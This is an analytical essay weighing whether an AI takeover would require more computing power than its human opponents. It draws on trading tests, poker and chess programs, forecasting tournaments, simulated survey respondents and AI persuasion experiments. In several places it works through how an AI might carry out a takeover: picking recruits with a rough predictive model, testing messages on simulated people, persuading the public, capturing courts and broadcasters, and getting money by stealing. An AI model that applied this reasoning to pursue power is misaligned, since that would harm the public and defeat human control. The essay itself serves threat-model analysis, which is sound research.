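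Still, the test could have missed an edge large enough to make a fund rich. All the models that traded actively tended to choose shares with good news, and the correlation between Wang's news score and the next week's returns was 0.004. But the margin of error is about ±0.03, so the true correlation could be 0.02, as in Grinold's example.

*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tested models on Chinese shares, hiding the companies' identities and giving the models only prices. According to Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks* (2026), one model earned 85.3% from the start of 2024 to April 2026 and another lost 24.2%, while the index returned 36.9%. Wang notes that most of the models' earnings came from the market and from investing styles.

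The main evidence on the other side comes from *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026). From April 2025, a leading model searched the web every day and rated every company in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies. It showed skill at identifying the biggest winners, even after trading costs, but the advantage faded quickly beyond its top choices. Since the ratings were live, the model couldn't have known the outcomes. The result would be more convincing if other groups replicated it in other markets and periods.

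Hotz's prediction has been fairly accurate for language models that trade on public information. But the tests don't show that compute was the limiting factor, and most of the models tested are weaker than the best current ones. Nof1's founder blames poor judgement about how much each piece of information matters, bad timing and too much trading.

### Two predictors can't both be right

A more general argument for Hotz comes from the physicist David Wolpert. His *Physical limits of inference* (2007) proved limits on prediction that hold whatever the laws of physics are. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) develops them further. It shows that every predicting device has something it can't reliably predict, and that no two devices can reliably predict each other if each can choose its question independently of the other.

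Suppose machines A and B each answer yes or no. A's question is "Will B say yes?" and B's question is "Will A say no?" The two answers match if A is right and differ if B is right, so A and B can't both be right, however much compute they have.

The theorem rules out two perfect predictors in one world, but it allows an AI to predict people much better than they predict it. In each round of this example, one machine is right, and that machine could be A in 99 rounds out of 100.

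Game theory offers a different way to handle an opponent who is also thinking. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. When two players have strictly opposed interests, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average unless the rules favour the other side. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks each option with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, even one with a million times the compute.

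With more players, or interests that only partly conflict, this protection disappears. In general, nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding an equilibrium in such games, and even approximating one is hard. Finding one might not help either. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) gives the example of lemonade sellers who each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far apart as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but if each seller works out a different one, they may end up side by side.

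Politics and war often have several sides with partly shared interests, which may make good strategy intractable for an AI to find. The humans opposing it would face the same difficulty, and a program can win at poker without solving the game.

### Poker and Stratego

Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus plays no-limit Texas hold'em with six players. It learned by playing against copies of itself, starting with random moves. After a practice hand, it calculated how much more or less it would have won by taking each of the other actions, and chose the better actions more often from then on. It treated similar hands as identical and considered no more than 14 bet sizes at a time. Training took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at 2019 cloud prices.

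During a game, the poker program Pluribus searches ahead from the current hand without simulating anyone's thinking or adapting to particular opponents. It considers four ways each player might continue: with Pluribus's own basic strategy, or with a version of it that folds, calls or raises more often. It computes what it would do with every hand it could hold, so that its bets don't reveal its cards.

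Pluribus played 10,000 hands of poker against professionals who had each won more than a million dollars at the game. Thirteen of them took turns, five at a time. After a correction for some of the luck, Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the compulsory opening bets), with a standard error of 2.5. Brown and Sandholm call this a very high win rate. A program with no edge would have done as well less than 3% of the time. Pluribus also won 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands when single professionals played against five copies of it.

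The poker program Pluribus ran on two ordinary processors, which together can do roughly 2 × 10¹² operations per second. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵, as Carlsmith's estimate suggests, Pluribus won with less than a thousandth of its five opponents' combined processing power. Hotz's rule that winning requires more compute than everyone else in the contest has is false for poker.

A Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of over 10³³ possible ways, while a poker player's two hidden cards allow only 1,326 possible hands. Companies had spent millions of dollars on Stratego programs without beating the best humans. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called Ataraxos that was trained for a few thousand dollars. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with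 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

Ataraxos guesses the opponent's hidden pieces using a neural network trained on its own practice games. The network generates likely arrangements of those pieces, and the program plays out its possible moves against a sample of these arrangements, then adjusts its choice based on the results. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos, but the program couldn't adapt to him.

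*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar result in an online war game in which players see only part of the map and don't take turns. After a week of training on four GPUs, the program beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

### What the games leave out

All these programs had an exact copy of the game to practise in. The Generals.io simulator runs at more than 40 million frames per second on one GPU. Sokota and colleagues say their approach brings practical AI within reach for problems with fast, accurate simulators. Nobody has such a simulator for a government or an army. An AI could practise against a learned model of people, but it might learn to exploit the model's mistakes instead of learning to beat real people.

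The rules also protect the programs from most of what people do when they are losing. A poker player can't change the rules, team up with the rest of the table or turn off the program. Even within fixed rules, people sometimes catch up. Brown and Sandholm mention that programs beat top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, but humans learned to beat the programs with more experience.

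A game-playing program can also lose and play again. Pluribus lost many hands and still made a profit, and Ataraxos's one defeat did little harm to its overall result. But if a takeover attempt failed and alerted people, they might not allow another.

The games show that beating intelligent rivals doesn't require simulating them or having more compute than they do, but not that an AI could win without either where it can't practise and its opponents can change the rules.

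### Where an advantage lasts

The market is a poor model for many other contests because trading on an advantage uses it up. Each purchase moves the price towards its correct value, and well-funded rivals watch for such moves. If Medallion's trades hadn't moved prices, the fund could have grown much larger.

In other contests, winning makes the next win easier. A government that takes over the courts and the broadcasters can use them to win the next election, and a company whose product becomes the standard keeps its customers partly because everyone else uses it. An AI that gained this kind of advantage wouldn't have to keep predicting better than everyone else to stay ahead. It could also get money without beating the stock market, by doing ordinary work or stealing.

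Secret flaws in software fall somewhere in between. An attacker can use one many times, but once defenders discover it, they can repair every copy of the program. If defenders search for the same flaws with AIs as good as the attacker's, the contest becomes more like a market and Hotz's argument gets stronger.

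## How well people and societies can be predicted

Share prices are unusually hard to predict because traders who find a pattern trade on it until it disappears. Most of what people do isn't traded, so it might be easier to predict. A takeover plan would require predicting things like whether an official will sign a document, how voters will react to a scandal or whether a government will fall. Some sceptics think no machine could ever model such things. Researchers have measured how well people and programs predict them, and most of the scores are low.

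### The case that nobody can model a society

The most sweeping argument comes from Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, now in a second edition with the same core argument as the first. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* went looking for the best book-length technical case against imminent AI doom and settled on theirs. In the first edition, Landgrebe and Smith number their steps, which run roughly like this:

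1. An AGI needs intelligence at least comparable to a human's.
2. The only way to engineer that is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So an AGI is impossible.

A second argument builds on the first. An AI that tried to improve itself without limit would need human help at first, so it would have to persuade people. Only an AGI could do that, so runaway self-improvement is impossible too.

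Landgrebe and Smith claim that AGI is mathematically impossible, comparing it to a perpetual motion machine. They say explicitly that more processing power and memory won't help. Their claim is therefore stronger than premise 4 of the computing argument, which is only that a good enough model would take too much computing power. If they are right about complex systems, no machine could model a society either, since a society consists of millions of people whose brains are such systems.

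Step 4 is plausible if it is about exact prediction, which chaos alone would rule out for many systems. Steps 2 and 3 are much weaker. Landgrebe and Smith consider other routes to an AGI and reject them, but engineers have built programs that converse, write software and win at Stratego without a predictive model of anyone's brain. If step 4 ruled out useful predictions of people, it would stop human planners too, yet people anticipate their colleagues well enough to run companies and stage coups.

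The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that a central planner can't collect the knowledge that keeps an economy going, because it is scattered among millions of people. A shipping agent knows which vessel is leaving half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is about to fail. Much of this knowledge changes daily, and nobody writes it down. Prices let people use it anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

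Hayek's central planner lacks data, so a faster computer wouldn't help. An AI could collect far more than any ministry could in 1945, from phones, invoices and cameras. It still couldn't collect knowledge people have never put into words, or decisions they won't make until they face the choice. But Hayek was arguing against authorities who wanted to allocate resources better than markets do. Someone who only wants power can leave the markets running and read the prices. The Soviet leadership ruled for about seventy years despite allocating resources badly.

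*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the magazine Reason, applies similar ideas to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. The reviewer objects that these are separate abilities, since a map app can predict a commute but can't clear the traffic. The reviewer argues that an AI that wanted to steer would have to experiment on the real world, where markets, societies and ecosystems respond to whoever interferes with them. The reviewer adds that social dynamics are computationally irreducible, meaning there is no shortcut to the outcome, so a superintelligence would face the same uncertainties as human planners despite having more computing power.

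The review offers no evidence that societies are irreducible, and irreducibility would only prevent exact predictions. The point about interference is better, because while the AI learns something from each experiment on people, they may also learn something about the AI. Still, an AI would have an advantage over human planners if it found patterns in society that they had missed. Measurement is needed to determine whether such patterns exist.

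### Predicting what happens to people

The best-known measurement is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised and described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used data from a long-running study of American families who each had a child in a large city around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the parents, teachers and children over many years, visited their homes and tested the children's vocabulary. The organisers gave contestants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine.

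For half the families, contestants also received six outcomes from when the child was 15: the child's grades and perseverance, whether the household had been short of necessities or lost its home, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. This was easier than real forecasting because contestants could learn from the outcomes of other children at the same age. In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many using machine learning.

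The organisers scored the predictions by R², which compares a model with someone who guesses the average every time:

R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors ÷ the squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best teams scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

An R² of 0.2 means that a model's squared errors are, on average, 20% smaller than those from guessing the average every time. The typical error is only about 11% smaller, because √(1 − 0.2) is about 0.89. If guessing the average grade were typically wrong by 0.70 points on a four-point scale, the best model would still be wrong by about 0.63.

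A model with only four variables did nearly as well as the winners and better than many of the teams. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, plus an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, and every team predicted badly for the same few families.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tested 484 outcomes from the same study, in case the original six had been an unlucky choice. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Their elaborate procedure typically raised R² by only 0.01 over a model with a single variable. The successes were mostly unsurprising.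 For example, the child's sex and height at nine predicted height at 15 about as well as the best model did.

Online popularity is easier to predict, at least with enough data. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) used 852 million tweets from February 2015 to predict how many times other users would pass on a link that someone had tweeted. Its best model reached an R² of 0.48. Using only information about the link itself gave an R² below 0.05. The best single predictor was how widely that person's earlier tweets had spread, which predicted nearly as well as all the variables together.

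| What researchers tried to predict | Best R² | Fall in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The median outcome of 484 at age 15 | 0.03 | 1.5% |
| Job loss, loss of home, job training, perseverance | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| School grades and material hardship | 0.2 | 11% |
| How far a link spreads on Twitter | 0.48 | 28% |
| Household income | 0.53 | 31% |
| Whether the main carer is married to the child's other parent | 0.63 | 39% |

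The outcomes near the bottom of the table change slowly, so models predict them well mostly by assuming they will stay the same. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) likewise warns that the h-index, a common measure of a researcher's influence, looks very predictable mainly because it accumulates over a career and can't fall. Someone planning a takeover would care more about sudden changes, which these models predict worst. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the largest errors in predicting job loss and loss of a home were for the families who experienced them.

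A weak predictive model can still be useful to someone who can choose whom to approach. Suppose a recruiter scores 10,000 people with a model whose R² is 0.2 and approaches only the 1,000 with the highest scores. If the scores and outcomes follow bell curves, the average outcome for those 1,000 will be about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, higher than that of 78% of the population. The recruiter will still be wrong about many of them individually, which matters little if a refusal does no harm but a great deal if one of them goes to the police.

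### Where the errors come from

Researchers disagree about why the scores in the Fragile Families Challenge were so low. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists three possible explanations: that social scientists understand child development poorly, that the outcomes are inherently unpredictable, and that a few thousand families are too few for machine learning.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, split the error into two parts:

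average squared error = differences in outcome among people who look identical in the data + squared gap between the model's prediction and the true average for those people

They call the first part irreducible error, because no algorithm can tell apart two people with identical records. The name is slightly misleading, since new information about them could reduce the error. They call the second part learning error, which better methods and more training cases can reduce. Extra computing helps to the extent that it makes better methods possible.

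Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to learn why the predictions were wrong, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse at school than the winning model predicted. One boy, whom they call Charles, attended an online school. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15, but he reported 1.75. That term he was working in the basement, where he often played video games instead. His mother found out and moved him back upstairs, and his grades recovered. Another child, Bella, began to struggle after her father died. Both events happened after the data ended at age nine, so no model could have used them. The interviewers also looked for facts that the study should have recorded earlier. They found some that mattered in particular cases, but no short list that would have greatly improved the predictions overall.

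More computing power doesn't by itself supply missing information. Cantrell and colleagues cite a study in which data from a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than the records of a much larger population, largely because the survey recorded whether people planned to have children. An AI with access to people's messages might learn such plans without asking. Reading the messages would take some computing power, but getting access to them would be harder.

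Chance is a separate obstacle, and Martin and colleagues tried to measure it by simulation. They built an artificial network of 7 million users and released links into it 8 billion times. Each user who received a link passed it on to each follower with a fixed probability. The researchers knew all the starting conditions, including exactly how catchy each link was. When all links were equally catchy, the best possible R² was about 0.93. When catchiness varied by 15% around a typical level, it fell to 0.60, because chance determined whether a few very catchy links spread widely. The best possible R² also fell quickly when the researchers knew the catchiness only roughly. Twitter is more complicated than the simulation, so the exact ceilings mean little, but the results show that chance can limit prediction even when the starting conditions are known perfectly.

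Watching how a post first spreads improves a forecast of its success more than further analysis beforehand does. Martin and colleagues note that forecasters do much better with this early information, just as a film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total earnings. They exclude such forecasts because they don't show anyone how to create a success. The forecasts would still be useful to a planner who had released a hundred messages and wanted to know which to keep promoting.

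People may also react to the forecast itself. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll, but a poll showing the candidate ahead makes some supporters stay home, which lowers the candidate's share by a quarter of a point for every point the poll shows above 50. If a pollster publishes 60%, the candidate will get 57.5%. But a forecast of 58% comes true, since 60 − 0.25 × (58 − 50) = 58. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that such a self-consistent forecast exists whenever the public's response changes smoothly with the forecast. Working it out takes almost no computing, but the pollster has to know how people will respond. A planner can avoid this problem by keeping its forecasts secret, although people may still react to what it does.

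The remaining source of error is weak models, the only one that more compute reduces directly. More compute seems to offer little further gain on the Fragile Families data. Cantrell and colleagues' full run took 959 hours of computing, about 40 days on one machine, and hardly improved on one-variable models that run in seconds. They used standard methods, though, and say it is still unclear how well newer ones, such as models already trained on many other tables of data, would do. Larger samples would also help, with diminishing returns.

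### Forecasting politics

A takeover plan would depend more on how institutions behave than on outcomes such as one child's grades. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts on such questions for about twenty years and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected about 82,000 forecasts, in the form of probabilities, from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether something would increase, decrease or stay the same. On average, the experts would have scored better if they had given each answer a probability of one third. Simple rules that extended recent trends also scored better than the experts.

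Later work was more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence agency ran a forecasting tournament, and Tetlock and his colleagues entered thousands of volunteers. The top 2%, whom they named superforecasters, stayed ahead year after year, so luck can't explain most of their lead. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. But the experts in Tetlock's earlier research were close to chance on questions five years away, and nobody has shown that superforecasters do much better at that range.

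The superforecasters had no special data and little computing power. They read the news, started from how often similar events had happened before, and adjusted their estimates in small steps. So some people can predict about three times as far ahead as others from the same public information. This is evidence that human forecasters had not already reached the limit of what can be predicted, so a machine might do better.

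AI has since caught up with most human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests models on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so they can't have memorised them. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. When the test began in 2024, the best language models did no better than members of the public. In October 2025, the institute reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101, ahead of the public. By extending the trend, it estimated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with an uncertainty range of December 2025 to January 2028.

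Metaculus, a forecasting website, holds seasonal cups in which AIs compete against people. In the summer of 2025, the best AI, built by the British start-up Mantic, came eighth. In 2026 an AI won a cup for the first time. Each cup has only a few dozen questions, so luck strongly affects who wins. The scoring also rewards answering every question and updating the answers often, which an AI can do without getting bored. That stamina would also be an advantage outside tournaments, but it is different from having deeper insight into politics.

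Sceptics can point out that even the winners are often wrong, and that most of the questions concern the next few weeks or months. A plan that depended on a particular chain of political events over ten years would almost certainly fail, whoever made the forecasts. People who worry about a takeover can answer that the AI's opponents also have to forecast, and that most of them do so less accurately than superforecasters. Both are right, since the record rules out predicting the distant future in detail but also suggests that an AI could soon predict the near future somewhat better than nearly everyone else.

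It is harder to say how much that advantage would help in a takeover. Tournament forecasters predict events they don't influence, but an AI attempting a takeover would need to predict how people would respond to its own unprecedented actions, and nobody has a track record on questions like that. Governments could also use their own AI forecasters, which would reduce the AI's advantage.

### Simulating the public

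An AI could test its messages on simulated people instead of forecasting events. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which answered survey questions as that person. They asked the real people the same questions twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always give the same answer twice. The simulations matched a person's answers 85% as well as the person did two weeks later. Simulations given only basic facts such as age, sex and race reached about 71%.

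Much of that accuracy comes from knowing what most people answer. In 2025 a team including Tianyi Peng and Olivier Toubia compared such "digital twins" with the people they were modeled on, in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between a twin's answers and the person's averaged only about 0.2, which means an R² of about 0.04 at best. That is close to the median that Cantrell and colleagues found for life outcomes, even though the twins only had to predict answers to questions, not events years away. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's.

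Simulations have predicted crowds much better than individuals. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to imitate the participants in 70 survey experiments, which involved more than 100,000 people in total. Most of the experiments tested how different messages changed people's opinions. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, though GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects. The correlation was just as high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training ended.

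Crowds are easier to predict than individuals because individual quirks cancel out. If each prediction of a person's behaviour is off by about 50 percentage points and the errors are independent, the error in the average of 10,000 people is about 50 ÷ √10,000, or half a point. Cantrell and colleagues saw a mild version of this in their data, where scales that combined several questions had a median R² of 0.06, against 0.02 for other outcomes. Hayek made a similar point in his 1974 Nobel lecture, saying that economists could often predict the general pattern of events but not the particulars.

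Questioning more people doesn't cancel out errors that their answers share. Polls before the 2020 US presidential election overstated Joe Biden's lead by about four points on average, even though pollsters had questioned hundreds of thousands of voters. Language models seem prone to similar errors. When James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT imitate respondents to an American election survey, the average answers were close to the real ones, but the relationships between answers were often wrong. The results also changed when they altered the wording slightly or repeated the test a few months later. An AI that relied on simulated respondents could be confident but wrong about how a whole country would react to something new.

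Testing a message on simulated people takes little computation. If 1,000 simulated people each read a 500-word message and reply in 100 words, the model handles 600,000 words, so a single data centre could test huge numbers of messages a day. Premise 4 therefore looks false for this use of a world model. The main uncertainty is whether the simulated people resemble the public closely enough, and adding processors won't resolve it.

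### Persuading people without predicting them

Landgrebe and Smith assume that a machine short of AGI couldn't persuade people well enough to get their help with highly complex goals. Nobody has tested quite that, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested persuasion directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In four experiments with 6,923 people, AIs and human persuaders held nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

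The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation. For a second attempt, they could study their earlier transcripts, practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place.

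| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 to 14 points |

In the first two experiments, no individual persuader beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain. In the fourth, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

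The AI achieved this by using the same general strategy with everyone, as the researchers had told it to. For the policy topics, that strategy was to supply a lot of information. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. The AI beat the experts without a detailed model of the people it was talking to, which is strong evidence against premise 3, at least for persuasion. It also needed little computing, since it wrote only about 1,900 words in a typical conversation.

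The setting favoured the AI, though. Participants had signed up and were paid to read long messages from a stranger. In ordinary life, people can close the chat, and they may trust two sentences from a friend more than twenty facts from a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that how many people see a message often matters more than how persuasive it is. Donating up to £1 is also a much smaller request to agree to than handing over a password or obeying an unlawful order.

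Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating. An AI that depended on changing people's minds would probably have to keep talking to them. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, but nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

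## Planning with an incomplete model

The AI that out-persuaded champion debaters had no detailed model of the people it talked to. People who reject the computing argument think good planning usually works without one. They think results depend mainly on how a planner uses its computing power, and that a few well-known shortcuts can cut the amount it needs by many orders of magnitude. The best evidence for this comes from games. It is much less clear how well the shortcuts would work in a takeover.

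### Good enough in the time available

In the 1950s, economists usually assumed that people know all their options, foresee the results and choose the best one. Herbert Simon, who worked on both economics and AI, wanted to replace this assumption with what he called bounded rationality, the rational behaviour possible with the information and computing capacity people actually have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, one of his examples was chess. To find the best move by exact calculation, a player would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe, yet people still manage to play.

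A planner with limited computing power has to take into account the time and computation that thinking uses. The statistician Leonard Savage imagined someone betting on a distant digit of π. Standard decision theory requires her to work out the digit, even if the calculation costs more than she could win.

Simon's alternative was satisficing, which means setting a minimum standard in advance and taking the first option that meets it. If one option in 100 is good enough and a planner examines them at random, it needs 100 tries on average and has a 99% chance of succeeding within 459. These numbers depend on how common good-enough options are, and they are practically the same for a million options as for 10²⁰. If only one plan in 10¹⁵ works, random search is hopeless, and the planner needs a way to find the promising ones.

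Rough models can be good enough too. In the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes tried to predict how happy couples would say they were by subtracting how often they fought from how often they made love. All twelve unhappy couples fought more often than they made love, but only two of the thirty happy couples did, so the subtraction classified 40 of the 42 correctly. This was easier than forecasting because it described marriages as they were at the time. Dawes also stressed that someone had to know which two things to count, and arithmetic couldn't determine that.

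### Judging positions instead of searching

A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position. Looking ten moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, means examining about 600 trillion lines of play. A player who can judge a position well could stop after two moves and compare about 900 positions.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned such judgement by playing against itself. For any position, its neural network estimates the likely result and gives each move a probability of being worth playing. A search then explores the moves, going next to whichever has the highest value of

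average result so far + c × probability × √(visits to the position) ÷ (1 + visits to the move)

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) uses this rule with c = 1.5. Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times and has tried move A 90 times and move B 9 times. The network gave A a probability of 60% and B 10%, but the average result is 0.1 after A and 0.3 after B, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A scores about 0.20 and B scores 0.45, so the search tries B next. An unvisited move with a probability of one in a thousand gets a bonus of only 0.015, so the search may never try it. Ignoring such moves avoids most of the computation, but the search can miss a brilliant move that the network considered very unlikely.

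In 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional chess programs. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish searched 70 million (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). Critics complained that Stockfish had too little memory for storing positions. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, under conditions that answered most of the complaints, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

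AlphaZero searched fewer positions than Stockfish, but it didn't necessarily do less computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) estimates that AlphaZero needed about 1.8 billion operations to evaluate one position, so evaluating 80,000 a second would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Stockfish's 64 processor threads could probably do a few trillion a second. AlphaZero also trained for about nine hours on 5,000 of Google's AI chips, as much chip time as its four-chip playing machine would use in 16 months. A sceptic can fairly say that AlphaZero beat Stockfish with more computing power.

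Stockfish's history is better evidence, because its versions can be compared on the same hardware. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network, which made each evaluation slower but more accurate, and the program became clearly stronger. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) compares several versions on a position from one of AlphaZero's wins. The older versions searched about 7.5 million positions a second and slightly favoured Black, who went on to lose. The first version with a network searched about 4.6 million a second and did not favour Black.

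### Chess without search

Some networks play chess well with almost no search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained one on 15.3 billion Stockfish evaluations of moves in positions from 10 million human games. It predicts how good each legal move is and plays the one it rates highest. Against people in fast online games, it earned a rating of 2895, which the researchers called grandmaster level.

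That label probably overstates its strength. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) points out that the same network rated only 2299 in a tournament against programs, and that nobody has tested such networks against people in slow games. The only reported games outside online play are five wins by a related network over one player rated about 2100, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). Miłosz and colleagues prefer to call these networks masters, which is still an impressive level for a program that doesn't look ahead.

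Monroe and Chalmers then matched the DeepMind network with about a thirtieth of the computing per move, mainly by changing how their network represents the relations between squares. A bishop's square, for example, can draw information from the diagonals instead of from its neighbours. They also describe a game in which Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and estimated its winning chance at over 99%, although the game was heading for a draw. Their network found the only move that saved the draw, without searching. They chose that example to show off their network, though, and Stockfish is still the better player overall. In April 2026 it was about 200 points ahead of Leela Chess Zero, the program their networks belong to, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

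Programs lose a lot without search. In the tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela rated 2858 with 400 simulations per move and 2292 when it simply played its network's favourite move. The stronger version would score about 96% against the weaker one. The gap is even bigger in Go, where DeepMind reported a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero with search and 3,055 without. Braun measured how strength grows with the amount of search, using a small chess network that he had trained in 2.5 days on one machine with eight GPUs:

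| Searches per move | Rating | Expected score against the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 69% |

A planner with good judgement gets most of the benefit from a little search, and each further tenfold increase in search helps less. This supports the view that rough planning is enough. But it also means that an AI with ten times its rivals' computing power would have only a modest advantage if their judgement were as good as its own.

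The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained also sometimes drew or even lost games from overwhelmingly winning positions. Many moves look certain to win in such positions, and because the network has no memory of its earlier moves, it can switch from one winning plan to another without finishing any. Ruoss and colleagues therefore had Stockfish choose the moves in those positions. Stockfish also generated the training data, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor. Learned judgement lets a planner do less computing for each decision because much of the computing was done beforehand.

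### Subgoals

Suppose a plan has 20 steps with 10 options at each. That makes 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. Suppose the planner can also name three situations to pass through, which split the plan into four blocks of five steps. Each block has 10⁵ sequences, so if the blocks are independent, the planner has to check only 4 × 10⁵ in total, which takes the same computer less than a thousandth of a second.

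This makes the search 250 trillion times smaller, but only if the planner chooses the right subgoals. If a subgoal is impossible to reach or doesn't lead to the goal, the search of that block fails and the planner has to think of another subgoal. People usually get subgoals from experience. Someone starting a restaurant knows she'll need premises, a licence and a cook before she knows how to get any of them.

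Abstraction helps in a similar way by leaving out detail. A traveller from Leeds to Lisbon first chooses between flying and driving, and thinks about which station door to use only when she reaches the station.

Subgoals can also interfere with each other. An example from the 1970s, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, uses three toy blocks. Block C is on block A, block B is beside them, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. If a planner treats these as two separate jobs and puts A on B first, it has to take A off again before it can move B. If it puts B on C first, A is stuck at the bottom of the pile. The solution is to take C off A, put B on C, and then put A on B, but a planner working on one subgoal at a time won't find it.

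How much computing such interference adds depends on how much the planner has to know about the other blocks when planning each one. If each of the first three blocks can end in 100 different ways that matter later, the planner has to search every later block from 100 starting points, and the total rises from 400,000 to about 30 million, which is still easy. If every detail of every earlier step matters, the total goes back up to 10²⁰. A takeover plan would probably be somewhere in between. For example, raising money quickly could attract attention that made it harder to keep the rest of the plan secret.

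Dividing up the work is a problem for groups of AIs too. In a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argued that even millions of virtual researchers might be limited by how well they could split up their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

### Replanning and keeping options open

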